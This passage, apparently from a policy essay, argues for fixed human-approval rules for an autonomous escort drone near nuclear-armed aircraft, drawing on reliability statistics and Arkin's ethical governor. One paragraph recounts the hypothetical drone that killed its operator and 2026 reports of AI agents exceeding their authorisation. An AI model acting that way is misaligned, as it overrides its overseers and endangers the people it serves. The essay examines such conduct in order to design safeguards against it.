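Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far self-driving cars would have to travel without an accident to show that they were safe. The same method works for any series of independent trials. If a system fails in a fraction p of trials, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. For 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below p, testers need enough trials that a system failing at rate p would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean record:

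n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of one in a million, n is 2,995,731. Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three, explained in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*. If nothing goes wrong in n trials, the upper limit on the risk is about 3/n. By this rule, a limit of one in a million needs about three million trials without a failure, and the stricter limit of one in 11 million would need about 33 million.

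A hundred drones, each flying two test encounters a day, would take 41 years to complete three million encounters. A thousand computers, each simulating one encounter a minute, would take about two days, but the result would cover only the weather, jamming and opponents that the programmers had thought to simulate. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trials. If engineers then fixed the fault, they would have a new program and, strictly speaking, should start counting again.

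Test encounters also tend to resemble one another, so they are rarely independent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that a perfect record should sometimes give an assessor less confidence than a record with a few failures. Intuitively, an unbroken run of successes may mean the tests keep repeating one easy situation.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, lists nuclear-warhead arming among the uses of software on which lives depend. It concludes that the reliability of such software cannot feasibly be quantified. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers running 10,000 copies at once should expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli also considered running several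 separately written programs side by side, but found no good basis for assuming that such programs fail independently.

The escort drone poses a further difficulty because trials can measure how often it fires wrongly, but not how likely a wrongful shot is to start a nuclear war. If one wrongful shot in 1,000 led to war, the drone could fire wrongly in up to one encounter in 1,000 and stay within the one-in-a-million limit. About 3,000 clean trials would then be enough to show that it met the limit. But nobody knows whether the right figure is one in 1,000, one in ten or one in a million.

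This uncertainty is a reason not to let the software do the weighing at all. Suppose it calculates that a shot adds a one-in-ten-million risk of a nuclear exchange, which is within the one-in-a-million limit. If there is even one chance in 1,000 that the calculation is badly wrong and the real risk is one in 100, the overall risk is about one in 100,000, ten times the limit. So even a designer who cares only about expected consequences has a good reason to give the drone a fixed rule, because the errors in its estimates are likely to be much larger than the risks it has to compare.

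### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2006 Arkin, who directed the mobile robot laboratory at Georgia Tech, proposed to the US Army Research Office a way of confining armed robots to the laws of war, according to Communications of the ACM. The result included the ethical governor, which *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes as generally credited with being the first working example of ethical reasoning by a machine. Arkin named it after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out, and works as follows:

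1. The robot's control software proposes a lethal action.
2. The governor turns sensor data and mission information into simple logical statements, such as "target identified" or "target near a hospital". The design calls for a certainty figure with each identification, and for a threshold that people set before the mission.
3. It retrieves the rules that are active. Permanent memory holds prohibitions from the laws of war, and changing them needs permission from two people. Temporary memory holds the rules of engagement for the mission.
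4. It checks the prohibitions. If the action breaks even one, the governor blocks it.
5. It checks whether any mission rule requires the robot to fire. If none does, the governor also blocks the action.
6. It searches through the available weapons and release positions for an effective attack that would do little harm to others, then compares that harm with the importance of the target.
7. It either lets the attack go ahead or blocks it. After a block, the robot resumes its mission and the governor reports which rule was responsible.

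Arkin and his colleagues tried this on a simulated drone. In one scenario the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found and allowed a way to bomb the convoy that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

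The governor gave the hospital absolute protection, however important the target. It used tables of hypothetical values to weigh harm to the apartment building and the taxi against the importance of the convoy, so a sufficiently important target could have justified hitting the apartment building too. Anyone who adapts the governor for an escort has to decide whether to give an aircraft that may carry nuclear weapons absolute protection, like the hospital, or to weigh harm to it against the target's importance, as with the taxi.

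*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) doubts that any known governor could judge whether an attack was proportionate. A flat ban on firing without supervision at aircraft that may be nuclear-armed avoids that judgement. But the governor still works only if the machine has classified the situation correctly, a problem raised in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Even people find it hard to tell soldiers without uniforms from civilians. Recognising an aircraft type from a list is easier, and the software need not work out what the aircraft is carrying.

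A fixed rule is also easier to check than an estimate of risk. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* reports that researchers used model checking to give guarantees about how an autonomous aircraft would make and carry out plans that involved ethical decisions. Model checking examines every state that a model of the program can reach, whereas testing samples only some. Model checking could show, for instance, that the drone's program never releases a weapon while the lock is on, but the sensors would still need trials because it could not show that the radar had identified the aircraft correctly.

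According to *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), governors evaluate single actions or short plans rather than a whole course of behaviour. An escort chasing an intruder could therefore make a series of individually permissible turns and end up off State B's coast. The paper proposes adding up a machine's deviations over time. A simpler remedy for an escort is a fixed limit on its distance from the bomber.

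The software that pursues the mission must also be unable to interfere with the veto. In 2023 a story spread that a US Air Force drone had killed its operator in a simulation. *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023) traced it to a conference talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the service's chief of AI test and operations, who later said he had misspoken. The Air Force called the story "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation" (Demarest, 2023, *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*). The story is therefore not evidence of how real drones behave, although Hamilton still thought the scenario possible. In 2026, however, AI companies reported real cases of their software agents exceeding what people had authorised them to do.

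### Ethical grounds for a fixed rule

A nuclear exchange could kill millions of people who had no part in the encounter. Scale alone does not require a prohibition, because a program that weighs harms can assign a larger number to that harm.

Irreversibility is a better argument for holding fire. If the contact is harmless, the drone loses nothing by holding fire. If the drone shoots it down, A can apologise but cannot undo the shot, and B may already be moving its missiles. Holding fire can also be irreversible, because A may lose the bomber and its crew. That would be terrible for A, but its leaders could still decide how to respond.

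A drone cannot be held responsible for a war, and its programmers have no authority to take their country into one. A president has that authority and can consider information the drone lacks, such as a telephone call with the other country's leader an hour earlier. Approving the drone's rules in advance could be seen as exercising the same authority, and it does make the president responsible for the rules, but a decision made months before the crisis cannot take account of that call.

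These arguments support different limits in the long run. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* recommends banning fully autonomous nuclear-weapon systems until the technology is better understood and proven. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, cites software's trouble with identifying objects, responding in real time and flying without GPS. The proposed ban covers systems that carry the weapon, not escorts, and the case for it would weaken as software improved. The argument from responsibility would still apply to a drone that never misidentified anything.

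### Objections to holding fire

**Inaction can also escalate a conflict.** If B shoots down a bomber with nuclear weapons aboard, A's leaders may believe an attack on all their nuclear forces has begun. Suppose losing the bomber carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a nuclear exchange, and firing at the contact carries a one-in-10,000 chance, whoever is aboard the contact. If the contact is certainly hostile and will destroy the bomber unless the drone fires, firing makes a nuclear exchange ten times less likely.

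If alarms are right only 9 percent of the time, however, the risks are almost equal, at about nine in 100,000 for holding fire and ten in 100,000 for firing. With two independent sensors, firing is again about nine times safer than holding fire. The objection is therefore strongest when the evidence is good. Good evidence would also make it easier for a person to approve the shot, so a rule that lets people authorise fire answers much of the objection, provided there is time to ask them.

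People make mistakes too. West Point cadets accepted about 8 percent of the wrong identifications that an AI gave them, and a frightened bomber crew might do worse. But people can catch more errors if they see the radar track, know what B has announced about its patrols, or can ask a command post. That is a reason to give them better information and more time, though neither guarantees that they will decide well.

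**Opponents can exploit a ban on attacking nuclear-capable aircraft.** If A's drones never fire at aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons, B can use those aircraft for ordinary attacks. This would not require cheating, because such aircraft routinely fly conventional missions. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), a critique of Arkin's design, warns more generally that a governor may block so many legitimate attacks that the weapon becomes useless. A ban that people can lift for a particular target gives B less to exploit, although B would still gain a few seconds, which may be enough in air combat.

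**Rules conflict when one's own warhead is at risk.** An escort must protect a nuclear-armed bomber, but a fixed rule forbids it from firing at an attacker that may be nuclear-armed. The governor ranks prohibitions above obligations, so the escort holds its fire. That ranking is easier to accept because the safety limits on American warheads make a nuclear explosion very unlikely even if the bomber is shot down.

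The escort drone can also do part of its duty without firing. It could jam the attacker's radar, release decoys or fly between the attacker and the bomber. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) describes a framework in which a machine with conflicting obligations adjusts its task and justifies the change, and cites related work on plans that achieve only some of their goals.

### Draft rules for an escort

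The following example rules are for an autonomous escort beside a nuclear-armed aircraft before any order to use nuclear weapons has been given. An air force would have to replace the example distances and times with its own.

1. **Unknown nuclear status.** Treat every aircraft, vessel or launcher of a type that can carry nuclear weapons as if it has them aboard. The software may not change this on the strength of its own sensors. A person with other information may.
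2. **Permission to fire.** Do not fire at such a target, or at anything that may have people in it, unless a person has approved that particular target within the last minute.
3. **Lost link.** If contact with both the bomber and the base fails for ten seconds, lock all weapons, cancel every approval and leave by the planned route. Keep the weapons locked after contact returns until a person unlocks them.
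4. **Self-defence.** Never fire to save the drone. To save the bomber, the drone may fire without approval at a missile already flying towards it, but not at the aircraft that launched the missile. This exception ends when the link fails.
5. **Handover.** Send the request early enough to give the crew at least twice the time that trained crews needed in tests. Show the radar track and camera picture beside the software's label, and state how often past alarms were right. If no answer comes, do not fire.
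6. **Limits on movement.** Stay within 50 kilometres of the bomber and do not cross a border, whatever the drone is following.

Rule 1 treats an aircraft that may carry nuclear weapons like the hospital in Arkin's simulation, except that a person can lift the protection. Rule 4 goes against a soldier's normal right of self-defence. Arkin has argued that a robot needs no such right and should value civilian lives above its own continued existence, and the same reasoning applies to a drone that might cause a nuclear crisis by protecting itself. Rule 4 also allows less than the American directive's exemption for supervised defences.

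The rules should run on a separate computer that the mission software cannot alter, and changing them should take two people, as in Arkin's design. The drone should immediately obey any authentic order to hold fire, even from one person, but it may have to refuse some orders to act. *Moral Rebel Agents* cites research on "intelligent disobedience", in which an assistant overrides a command that would violate safety, as a guide dog might refuse to lead its owner into traffic. Rule 6, for example, would make the drone refuse an operator's order to cross a border. The drone should be free to disobey only when disobeying is the more restrained choice, because A may lose the bomber if the drone refuses an order to attack, but refusing an order to stop could do far more harm.

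NTI wants the United States to prioritise research on fail-safe protocols for AI in uses with severe consequences, and to publish it where national security allows. If A published the escort's rules, B would know that a silent drone following its planned route is obeying its lost-link rule and has not begun an attack. But B would also know exactly when the drone will not fire. A could reasonably publish rules 3 and 6, which make the drone's movements easier to interpret, and keep the details of the others secret.

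### The encounter under the draft rules

In the hypothetical encounter, the unknown aircraft is 200 seconds from missile range. A program that weighed possible harms would fire only if it estimated that firing would raise the risk of a nuclear exchange by less than about one in 11 million. It would have no data for this estimate, so its behaviour would depend on a number its designers had guessed.

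Under the draft rules, the aircraft's type is enough to bar the drone from firing unsupervised. The drone immediately sends a request to the bomber. If trained crews took 40 seconds to decide in tests, rule 5 requires allowing at least 80 seconds, and more than that is available.

Besides firing or holding fire, the crew can turn the bomber away, since it is circling with no order to attack. If this cuts the closing speed to 100 metres a second, the approaching aircraft needs 600 seconds to come within range, three times as long as before. A harmless patrol aircraft will probably not follow. If the aircraft keeps following, that is better evidence of its intentions than the drone's label was, although B might be shadowing the bomber without planning to shoot.

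If the aircraft is hostile and the crew approves the shot in time, the drone fires much as an ordinary escort would. If nobody answers, the drone holds fire, and the aircraft may launch a missile from 30 kilometres. At 1,000 metres a second, the missile would arrive in 30 seconds. The drone may then try to shoot the missile down, but it could miss, and A could lose a crew that an unsupervised escort might have saved.

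Jamming is a harder case. B could cut the drone's links before attacking, and under rule 3 the drone would lock its weapons and leave the bomber undefended. Designers could let the missile exception in rule 4 apply even without a link. But the same jamming might corrupt the drone's navigation, and a drone that was wrong about the bomber's position could mistake the bomber for the threat or put it in the line of fire. If the bomber has not yet been ordered to attack, it should probably withdraw as soon as it loses its escort. A short-range, narrow-beam link between the two aircraft would be harder for B to jam, and would help more here than better target recognition.

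The false alarms also cause trouble for the crew. If the drone meets 20 unknown contacts on each mission, it will raise a false alarm about once every five missions, but a real attack will come only about once in 50. Most requests to the crew will therefore concern harmless aircraft. After ten of those, a crew may start refusing requests without looking at the evidence, or approving them to make the messages stop. The air force could include realistic attacks in training flights so that crews see both kinds of alarm, and measure how often crews look at the radar track before they answer.
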